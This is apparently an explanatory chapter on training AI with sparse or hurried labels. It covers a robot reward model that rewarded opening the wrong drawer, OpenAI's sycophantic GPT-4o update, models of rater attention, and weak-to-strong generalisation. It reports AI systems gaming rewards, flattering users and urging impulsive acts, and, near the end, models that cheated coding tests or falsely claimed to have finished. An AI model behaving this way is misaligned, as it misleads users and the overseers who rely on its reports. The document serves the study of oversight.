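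The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position. If training made it favour one position, it would stack more of whichever cube lay there and fewer of the other. A wrong stack therefore replaced a correct one, so the relevant comparison was between their scores.

Robometer scored stacks from the second position higher than stacks from the first, at least when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target. With the decoy in the second position, wrong stacks averaged 0.67 and correct ones 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on these scores would produce more wrong stacks. Over three training runs, wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts. Training on the simulator's own success signal eliminated them.

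The researchers then swapped the cubes' positions and predicted that wrong stacks would not increase. They fell from 18 per cent to zero, although the reward model, the policy and the cubes were the same. In a third arrangement, the target was back in the first position, but training used both the near-red decoy and a blue one. The policy made one choice of position for both decoys, and Robometer's combined scores for the two favoured the target's position. The researchers again predicted no increase, and wrong stacks fell from 18 per cent to zero.

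The swapped arrangement also shows how the rule can mislead. Wrong stacks there averaged 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts. Anyone who compared these two averages, as is right for the drawer task, would have predicted an increase in wrong stacks that didn't happen. An engineer has to work out which outcomes can replace each other, which in this case took some study of how the initial policy behaved.

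Luo and colleagues applied the rule to nine studies of the full policy, including two that tested a repair, and it gave the right answer in all nine. In seven, they made the prediction before training. In the other two, the drawer studies that used Robometer's ordinary score, they explained the result afterwards. These two included the main drawer study.

A team with few labels can run this check, because it requires labels for only one batch of attempts by the initial policy, between 120 and 512 in these studies. If a person spent 30 seconds on each video, labeling 512 would take a little over four hours, while labeling all 5,040 attempts from a single training run would take 42. The check would also have flagged the problem on the real arm. In 120 videos of the initial policy, Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

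But the person has to record which drawer the arm opened. If they only write "failed", the record won't distinguish attempts where it opened the wrong drawer from attempts where it achieved almost nothing, and the check depends on that distinction.

### Putting the other objects back

Robometer's scores depended on the kind of task in the instruction but hardly on which drawer it named. When Luo and colleagues rescored stored attempts with the instruction "pick up the cup", every outcome averaged below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, higher than the 0.60 for those that had opened the top one. RoboReward-8B also scored the wrong drawer higher, but by a smaller margin. Subtracting the score under the wrong drawer's instruction from the score under the right one did not fix the problem, because the difference also ranked wrong-drawer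 failures above successes.

The repair that worked changed the images instead. After each attempt, the software restored the simulator's state at each of the eight moments that Robometer scores. It moved every object that the instruction didn't name back to its starting position, rendered the images again and passed them to the same reward model. An attempt that had opened the upper drawer now looked as if it had opened nothing. Wrong-drawer failures scored 0.19 on average, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

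Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as in the control. On the real arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer 10.8 per cent of the time. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had caused the most trouble, wrong stacks fell to zero and correct ones rose from 19 to 82 per cent.

The fault remained when the researchers rendered the images again without moving anything back, so the reset was what mattered. They also tried giving zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. This failed on the drawer task because 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer, and training with that rule cut successes to 25.

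Re-rendering requires no labels, only a simulator and a list of the objects each instruction names. It also removes evidence of side effects. If the arm knocked over a cup while opening the correct drawer, the software would stand the cup up again before scoring the attempt. Designers would need a separate penalty to discourage such side effects.

Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise success in the drawer task, using 384 attempts labelled by the simulator. Three-quarters of these came from policies produced by earlier training, including training against a learned reward, so the labels covered the kind of behaviour that optimisation leads to. They then used the classifier's output as the reward for a different initial policy, which had already had some training on learned rewards. Success rose by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-drawer failures. From the same starting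 point, training with the score from Robometer, a general model trained on a million recordings, had raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. This comparison covers only one task.

### Would more labels have fixed Robometer?

The drawer study can't answer this, because it used finished reward models and never varied the number of labels used to train them. Other work suggests that examples of failure help. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) found that three leading robot reward models over-rewarded behaviour that people would penalise, including unsafe actions and shortcuts. They blame a shortage of recorded failures, which are costly to collect and which researchers often filter out or withhold. Even modest exposure to real failures reduced the errors.

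Liang and colleagues found something similar when they built Robometer. Adding failed attempts to its training data raised a measure of how well it ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. That version later rewarded the arm for opening the wrong drawer, although Liang and colleagues had trained it on mismatched tasks and instructions and had criticised RoboReward for giving top marks to robots that picked up the wrong object.

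Both reward models seem to have had too few recordings of the same action on a different object in the same scene, and Luo and colleagues recommend adding more. These should be easy to label, since anyone watching the video can see which drawer opened. In the false grasp of 2017, by contrast, the camera angle hid the error from the labellers.

The evidence comes from two simulated tasks, only one of which the researchers repeated on a real robot. They also knew to look for wrong-object failures. Their check requires a category for these failures, and the simulator supplied the labels. The check would miss an unexpected fault counted under "other failures" unless someone split that group further.

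Checking the top-scored attempts, as with the language model's answers, may avoid this problem. When Luo and colleagues pooled nearly 21,000 attempts from the second starting policy and the policies trained from it, 13 of the 16 that Robometer scored highest were wrong-drawer failures. Anyone who had watched those 16 videos would have seen the arm pulling out the upper drawer, even without having defined that kind of failure beforehand.

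## A ChatGPT update trained partly on quick user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the language model then used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it four days later because it was sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had trained the update partly with a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Millions of people could click those buttons, so labels were not scarce as they were for the simulated robot. But a rating made in a moment may be weak evidence of whether an answer was good for the person who asked.

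### From training to rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fuller of the company's two accounts. To update the model, OpenAI first trains it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several rewards, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The relative weights of these rewards affect the result. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

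Offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI weighed a few testers' impressions against the good test results and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

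The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

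The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the company had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test. Luo and colleagues would have made the same mistake if they had used Robometer's scores to decide whether their robot arm was opening the right drawer. The expert testers' judgements were closer to the true objective, but there were few of them and nobody could quantify them.

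### How much OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI is much less sure what made the model sycophantic than what it changed, what it tested and why it launched. In its first account, it attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the second, published on 2 May, it gave a more cautious "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It believed that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI does not report in either account that it retrained the model without the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which would have been the obvious way to find out whether that reward caused the sycophancy.

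Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose training gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.4. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.6, and any two leave 0.2. All three bring it to −0.2, so training starts to favour flattery, which testing each change separately would not reveal.

Later research supports part of OpenAI's explanation. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an automated grader to test whether people prefer agreeable answers. It compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two answers with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The more agreeable answer led by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, for which crowdworkers imagined they had written the requests, and by 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public website where people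 vote between two models' answers. It led by only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

But the averages don't show the gap in the cases that matter most. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The gap in Chatbot Arena also rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Chatbot Arena's voters probably resemble ChatGPT's users more than the other annotators do, so these results fit the suspicion about thumbs ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found some support for the suspicion about memory. Across 14 models, putting a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

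Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that training on preferences is not the main source of sycophancy. They ran three published tests on three openly documented models of 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. Models that had learned from example answers, but not yet from preferences, already scored at least 92 per cent as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3 went from agreeing with users' opinions 79.6 per cent of the time to 93.5 per cent, but most of this rise came after preference training, in a stage that rewards answers that software can check.

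So ChatGPT may have been somewhat sycophantic before it was trained on users' thumbs ratings. That would not explain the change in April, because the previous version of GPT-4o presumably had much the same early training and was less sycophantic. In addition, Yang and colleagues studied training on pairs of answers, which may not have the same effects as training on thumbs ratings.

OpenAI could have checked the reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings before training on it, much as Luo and colleagues checked Robometer. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* reports that, across several models and datasets, the excess of sycophantic answers among a model's high-scoring answers predicted the direction in which its behaviour would drift. The labels for such a check would have to be made more carefully than quick user ratings.

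### Attention and the true difference

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, offers a model of how much a hurried judgement reveals. It works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of choosing an answer divided by the probability of not choosing it. A value of 0 means an even split and 2 means 88 per cent. In the Bradley-Terry model, which the simulated robot's designers used, the log-odds equal the difference between the two rewards. Xing replaces this with

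log-odds = η + β × Δ.

Here Δ is the true difference between the answers, as the person would judge it after considering everything relevant. The multiplier β is attention, which is never negative and sets how strongly Δ affects the choice. The default term η covers influences that don't depend on Δ, such as the order of the answers or a preference for a familiar format.

Suppose someone asks about a flawed business plan, and a frank answer is better than a flattering one by Δ = 2. With no default, people choose the frank answer 88 per cent of the time at an attention of 1 and 55 per cent of the time at an attention of 0.1. People with an attention of 1 would also choose the better answer 55 per cent of the time if the two answers differed by only 0.2. A close vote can therefore mean that the answers are about equally good or that the difference is hard to see, and the Bradley-Terry model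 treats both cases as a small difference in reward.

The default term can do more damage. If a pleasant tone adds 0.5 in favour of the flattering answer, a hurried reader's log-odds for the frank one are −0.5 + 0.2 = −0.3, so they choose it only 43 per cent of the time. A careful reader still chooses it 82 per cent of the time. The hurried majority is now wrong, and collecting more of the same votes will only make the wrong result more certain. (Xing's model is about choices between two answers. A thumbs-up on a single answer presumably has the same weakness.)

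### A tenth of the attention needs a hundred times the labels

Even with no default, inattention is expensive. Suppose the first of two answers is either better or worse than the second by δ, and the task is to find out which from n independent labels. The information in one label is the KL divergence between its probabilities in the two cases, which is βδ × tanh(βδ/2), or at most (βδ)²/2. Xing shows that keeping the chance of a wrong conclusion to α or less requires

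n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²).

The square comes from sampling error. When βδ is small, attention moves the better answer's expected share of the vote away from one half by about βδ/4. With n votes, the random error in that share is about 1/(2√n). If attention falls to a tenth, so does the shift, and the random error must also shrink to a tenth, which takes 100 times as many votes.

For δ = 1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives a minimum of 4 labels with an attention of 1 and 324 with an attention of 0.1. A simple majority vote needs 11 labels with an attention of 1, when each person picks the better answer 73 per cent of the time, and about 1,080 with an attention of 0.1, when each picks it 52.5 per cent of the time.

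Uneven attention causes a further problem when one reward model has to fit many comparisons. Xing gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. If people easily see that B beats C but struggle to see that A beats either, their log-odds might be 0.1 for A over B, 0.1 for A over C and 0.5 for B over C. The majority then prefers the better answer in every pair, but no single set of scores fits all three log-odds. A's lead over B and B's lead over C add up to 0.6, while A's measured lead over C is only 0.1. The closest Bradley-Terry fit spreads this mismatch over the three pairs and gives scores of about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although most people preferred A to B.

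A larger reward model or more votes would not fix this. Xing proves that choices alone aren't enough to separate reward from attention and default, because many combinations of the three produce the same votes. Separating them requires additional information, such as a second set of labels from people who had more time.

### What the Chatbot Arena votes can show

If attention is uneven, real votes should contain mismatches like the one between A, B and C. Xing looked for them in 57,477 Chatbot Arena contests between 64 language models. Excluding ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, the largest connected group had 32 models and 15,001 votes. In that group, the best single set of scores failed to explain about 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log-odds. Sampling noise alone would produce an unexplained share of 2.5 per cent on average, and would produce one as large as 4.2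 per cent less than 1 per cent of the time. So one score per model can't fully explain the votes, but using one loses only about 0.003 bits per vote.

This doesn't prove that inattention was the cause, because the votes pool many people and prompts. If one pair of models was compared mostly on programming questions and another mostly on poetry, the results might not fit a single ranking even if every voter had read every answer closely. The result also depends on which pairs the website showed, and it is weaker if ties count as half a win for each side, since the chance of noise producing so large a mismatch then rises to 6 per cent.

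Xing reanalysed an older laboratory experiment and found evidence that people differ in β. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two bars was closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known. β, the strength of the link between that difference and the choice, varied sixfold between people. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Response time revealed a little more, since people averaged 2.2 seconds on ties and 1.4 seconds on the easiest pairs. Xing suggests recording response times when people label answers. A fast click on a chatbot's answer would still be ambiguous, because it could mean that the difference was obvious or that the user hadn't read the answer.

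### Many cheap labels or a few careful ones

Xing's formula suggests that, when differences are small, a label that costs 100 times as much is worth buying only if it raises attention more than tenfold. The same budget buys a hundredth as many of these labels, but the information in each one grows with the square of attention. If price is proportional to time, a 20-minute review would cost 600 times as much as a two-second click and would need about 25 times the attention to be worth buying.

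Some researchers expect a shift towards careful labels as models learn from fewer examples. If a model needs only a tenth as many comparisons, a saving like the one Asghari and colleagues reported, developers could spend ten times as much on each comparison with the same budget. Better models also make fewer mistakes that anyone can spot in seconds, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes takes time to find.

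However, greater sample efficiency doesn't by itself change which kind of label gives more information for the money. If clicks were merely noisy, a more efficient system would need fewer of them too. The case for careful labels is much stronger when quick ones are biased, as in the example with the pleasant tone, because collecting more clicks doesn't correct the bias. Efficiency then matters because it makes unbiased labels affordable. But systems may not become more efficient. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as small ones.

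Clicks also have advantages. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users rated one answer a week, OpenAI would get 5 million labels for almost nothing. Even at an attention of 0.05, they would carry as much information as 12,500 labels at full attention, provided they had no default. They would come from real conversations on every subject, so they could have far better coverage than labels from a small expert panel. Users also know things a reviewer doesn't, such as whether the advice worked. Careful labels also arrive later, when the policy may already have changed, as it did with the simulated robot.

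Both quick and careful ratings can come too soon. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied about 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment", in which an exchange with the chatbot may harm the user's judgement. People in such conversations at first rated them positively. A user who reads every word may still approve of an answer they later regret, so asking the same person again after a month may be more useful than asking for more thought on the day.

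The easiest improvement may be to use the ratings to choose which conversations to review. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so those conversations are worth reading carefully. But users also tend to give flattery a thumbs-up, so reviewers would have to read some of the best-rated conversations too, just as an engineer should watch the robot attempts with the highest scores.

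### Tests for flattery since the rollback

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let volunteers try some models first, and treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

OpenAI published its first sycophancy scores in August 2025, in the *GPT-5 System Card*. On conversations resembling real use, GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering 0.040, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was less common with the standard GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o, by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying users. These tests measured sycophancy in the answers themselves, whereas the A/B test in April measured whether users liked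 them. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and it does not say whether a different scorer produced the test results. If the same scorer was used for both, some of the improvement could come from over-optimising for that scorer.

Automated scorers can also favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a language model that followed written marking rules. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the rules emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when the rules played those values down.

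OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a more expensive approach. The company consulted more than 170 mental health experts about conversations with people in distress, and reports 65 to 80 per cent fewer answers that fell short of its standards. Anthropic's 2026 study of a million conversations found sycophancy in 25 per cent of those about relationships, a higher rate than overall. Anthropic wrote artificial training conversations based on the situations that most often led Claude to flatter. The rate in relationship guidance halved between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and other subjects also improved.

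ELEPHANT, a published test that Yang and colleagues used, looks for contradictions and so doesn't need careful labels. It takes disputes that people described on an online forum and retells each from the other party's side. A model that tells both parties they did nothing wrong has contradicted itself, and nobody has to decide who was right. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), the 11 models first tested sided with whichever party was asking in 48 per cent of cases.

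In August 2026, OpenAI again had conflicting test results before a launch. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) covers new default models for ChatGPT, which OpenAI tested in long conversations with simulated users designed to provoke bad answers. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as its predecessor on emotional reliance and other mental health problems but significantly worse on self-harm. Trials with real users showed no increase in undesirable responses in any of these areas. OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring it and investigate the disagreement. The simulated conversations are deliberately harder than ordinary use, so both results could be right. But a trial with real users can easily miss rare failures, and even a rare answer that encourages self-harm is dangerous.

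## Language models trained on easy questions and used on hard ones

Hard questions are the most expensive to label carefully. Anyone can mark a primary-school science answer in seconds, but even people with doctorates, or studying for one, get up to 40 per cent of some specialised physics problems wrong. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) cites that figure and examines whether developers can label easy questions instead and still get a model that does well on hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. Developers who try this hope that training on labelled cases will also cover the unlabelled ones. Sometimes it does, as when the plant-watering robot tended ordinary plants properly in the half of the room where it saw no scores.

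### School questions as preparation for a college exam

Hase and colleagues mostly used Llama-2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They put eight or ten questions with their answers in the model's prompt, or trained it lightly on 160, and then tested it on hard questions only. They compared its accuracy after easy examples with its accuracy after hard examples and with no examples at all. Their measure is

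supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none).

If the model gets 50 per cent of the hard questions right with no examples, 57 per cent with easy ones and 60 per cent with hard ones, the easy examples recover 70 per cent of the gap.

With easy examples in the prompt, models recovered between 70 and 100 per cent of the gap. This held for school science, college science and maths, trivia that requires combining several facts, and school maths problems, and for six ways of rating how hard a question is for people. Models recovered less when the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions was larger. On college questions, they recovered 74 per cent of the gap with examples from the eighth grade of American schools (age 13 or 14) and 57 per cent with examples from the third grade (age eight or nine).

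Hase and colleagues found that when labelling a hard question cost twice as much as labelling an easy one, spending the same budget on easy questions more often than not led to higher accuracy on hard ones. On the college questions, training on easy labels also gave better results when 10 per cent of the easy labels and 20 per cent of the hard ones were wrong. The researchers concluded that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought.

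### Weak supervisors and strong students

The labels in that study were correct but covered only easy questions. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had already studied labels that cover every kind of question but are sometimes wrong. They trained a small language model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a much larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The small model stood in for a person who has to judge work beyond their ability. Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the large model, the student, ends up more accurate than the small model, its supervisor.

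Burns and colleagues measured it by the share of the performance gap recovered, which later studies such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also use:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the accuracy of the same large model after training on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of questions right and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that gets 70 per cent right has recovered half of the gap between them, while a student that only matches its supervisor has recovered none.

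On 22 language tasks, including judgements of sentiment, common sense and ethics, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median recovery was only about 25 per cent, but mixing the supervisor's label with the student's own prediction during training raised it to nearly 80 per cent. If the supervisor gives an answer a 0.3 probability of being right and the student gives it 0.9, the software rounds the student's prediction up to 1. With a weight of 0.75 on that prediction, the student trains towards 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 instead of 0.3. This allows the student to keep a confident answer when the supervisor's label disagrees with it.

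Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people had preferred. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. In the example above, a student that recovered 10 per cent would get 62 per cent right instead of 70. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to train a policy on sparse labels, because the policy will learn from the reward model. Burns and colleagues measured only how often the reward models picked the preferred answer. They did not train a policy against one, and the drawer experiment showed that a reward model can be accurate on average and still have serious errors.

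The researchers did not explain the difference between the two kinds of task. One possible reason is that internet text often discusses facts and feelings but contains little that identifies what ChatGPT's raters like. The evidence loosely fits this explanation, since the share recovered rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the large model to predict the text of the ChatGPT answers, without the ratings.

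The measure can also be positive when training has made the student worse. If the large model would have got 75 per cent right with no labels, the student at 70 per cent has become worse through training, but it still counts as having recovered half of the gap. Something like this happened on chess puzzles, where students of very weak supervisors sometimes did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles. Hase and colleagues measured from the untrained model for this reason.

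### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They rated the difficulty of the questions in six benchmarks by how well thousands of language models had answered them. Their method comes from educational testing and has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, treating each attempt as a contest between a language model and a question. They split each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

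Training helped most on neighbouring difficulty levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and accuracy sometimes fell below what it had been before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with many college-level questions, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels but deteriorated quickly in the harder half. Kordi and colleagues think that earlier studies, including the one by Hase and colleagues, may have overestimated how much training on easy questions helps with hard ones.

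The two studies conflict less than this suggests, because they measure different things. Kordi and colleagues report the gain over the untrained model, while Hase and colleagues report the gain from training on easy questions as a share of the gain from training on hard ones. If accuracy on hard questions is 40 per cent with no training, 41 per cent after training on easy questions and 41.2 per cent after training on hard ones, the gain from easy questions is only one percentage point, but the share is 83 per cent. Readers can't calculate that share from Kordi and colleagues' results, which leave out tests at the same difficulty level as the training.

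The studies also differ in which questions they count as hard. One third-grade question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Large models from two families got it wrong, and the question ranked in the hardest tenth of its benchmark. Overall, Kordi and colleagues found little relation between how difficult questions are for people and how difficult they are for models. Labelling costs depend on what people find difficult, so the older study is closer to the designer's problem. If many questions that are easy for people are hard for models, that may partly explain why easy labels worked so well.

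Training methods probably matter as well. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, and some of their difficulty levels had fewer than 150 questions. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested several methods on problems such as planning, for example by training models on three-step plans and testing them on five-step ones. Training on easy problems alone improved results on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. Accuracy still fell as the problems became more complex. Kordi and colleagues also cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who found that reward models can carry over from easy to hard tasks where fine-tuned language models may not. That finding is more encouraging than OpenAI's 10 per cent, but it covers a narrower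 set of skills.

Newer weak-to-strong studies mostly find that the supervisor limits how much the student improves. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model improved much more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion parameters. Burns and colleagues likewise found that a wider gap between supervisor and student hurt in chess, but in their language tasks larger students recovered more. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the supervisor has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that labels it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. Training must also stop before the student learns the supervisor's mistakes.

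A small experiment in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) shows how the number of labels matters. The supervisor, a simple network, was right 85.1 per cent of the time. A larger network, the student, did about as well as the supervisor when trained on 75 of the supervisor's labels and surpassed it when trained on 2,000. With 20,000 labels, the student surpassed the supervisor early in training and then got worse. A student with unlimited labels and training time would reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, and so be no more accurate than its supervisor.

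### The case that a few thousand labels are enough

*Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, an online essay, describes a default view among researchers that a few thousand samples seem roughly good enough in practice. The reasoning is that the model has already learned the concepts in pretraining, by learning to predict huge amounts of text. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to indicate which concept the designer means. Picking one concept out of a thousand takes about ten bits of information, so a few dozen clear yes-or-no labels might be enough.

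The best support for this view is that some successes needed little labelling. Hase and colleagues used ten examples. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a language model's internal numbers, to tell true statements from false ones. All its training statements were about which of two numbers is larger. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe separated safe from malicious computer commands with an AUROC of 0.87, without any labels about computer security. But with an 8-billion-parameter model it reached only 0.67, while another method reached 0.75.

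A small number of labels is enough only if the concept the designer wants is already prominent in the model. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun and, without giving a model any labels, asked it to judge which of two poems was better. It did no better than guessing. That mistake would be easy to fix, since anyone can show the model a few dozen of the preferred poems.

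The problem is much harder when the labels fit two prominent concepts at once. On easy questions, the true answer and the answer a typical reviewer would give are nearly always the same. Easy labels therefore can't teach a model to give the true answer rather than the reviewer's, just as levels with the coin at the far end could not teach an agent to seek the coin rather than the far end. The two answers differ on hard questions where reviewers make mistakes. Burns and colleagues worry that future models will learn to give the reviewer's answer, because they will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. The student models in their experiments were less likely to imitate their supervisors, which were small language models, because pretraining had not taught them to do so.

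The essay rejects the default view and predicts that even all available human labour will not be enough for robust alignment, but it doesn't estimate how much would be needed.

### Errors that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give a more detailed reply in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They consider plans to have AI agents do the research meant to make later AI systems safe. Much of that research consists of tasks with no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. If agents learn from human approval, their remaining errors will be concentrated among those reviewers are least likely to catch.

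Reviewers who miss subtle errors could overestimate how much training has improved a model. Suppose 100 research reports contain ten obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90 per cent, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 10 per cent. They find ten of the 20. If training removes each kind of error in proportion to how often reviewers catch it, the next 100 reports will contain one obvious error and nine subtle ones, and reviewers will find an average of 1.8 of them. The number of errors they find will have fallen by 82 per cent, while the actual number will have fallen by half. They will also miss about four in five of the errors that remain, up from one in two before training.

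Bowkis and colleagues doubt that training on easier tasks avoids this problem. A developer might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design better ones. But without a way to judge the new tests, nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over. And if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn their flaws.

Their case rests more on argument than on measurement. They cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. These figures suggest that models behave worse when a task is too hard, but they aren't evidence that reviewers miss the worst errors, because the developers caught these ones. The argument doesn't undermine the results on exam questions, where somebody knows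 the correct answer, but it is a reason not to extend them to research whose quality people judge poorly.

### Tests that are easier than the real task

Researchers need the correct answers to measure success on hard questions, so every study of this kind uses questions that people have managed to answer. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific problems. The models may also have seen the test questions, or similar ones, during pretraining, an advantage they would not have on a question that nobody has answered.

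Known answers can also improve the method itself. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share recovered by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They found that moment by checking the student against the correct answers, which they called cheating. An engineer with only the supervisor's labels would have to stop at a worse moment.

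Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks have three convenient properties: no feature stands out to the model more than truth does, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built tests that each lacked one of these properties, and tried both methods that use labels for easy questions and methods that use no labels.

In one test, the model had to tell a correct solution to a school maths problem from an incorrect one, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When stray punctuation was added instead, accuracy usually fell by less than 5 points. In another test, the model had to judge whether a political claim was true, and nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the claim's political leaning better than its truth.

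The methods also performed poorly on rare cases. When 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples of computer commands were safe, no method had an AUROC above 0.75 except the probe trained on numbers, which did not use those examples. In a test that mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, which have no correct answer, the methods were about as confident on the political statements as on the maths. Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard examples, or averaging many probes, helped in some cases but not reliably.

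These experiments covered only prompts and probes, so fine-tuned models might do better. But OpenAI's confidence method has a similar weakness. It assumes that about half of the answers in each batch are right, and Burns and colleagues report that related methods failed when one answer was much more common than the other. A developer looking for rare malicious code would face the same imbalance.

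In real use, none of these failures would show up as a falling score, because there would be no correct answers to compare with. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. A developer could train a model on the non-experts' labels and have experts mark its work, which would at least reproduce the situation of a supervisor who can't judge the work reliably. They also suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended, so that it can't have read the answers. A few expensive expert labels may therefore be more useful as a test than as training data. (A later case covers how much a small checked sample can reveal.) But a test marked by experts will still miss any mistake that the experts would make themselves.

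## Assistants that must decide when to ask a person

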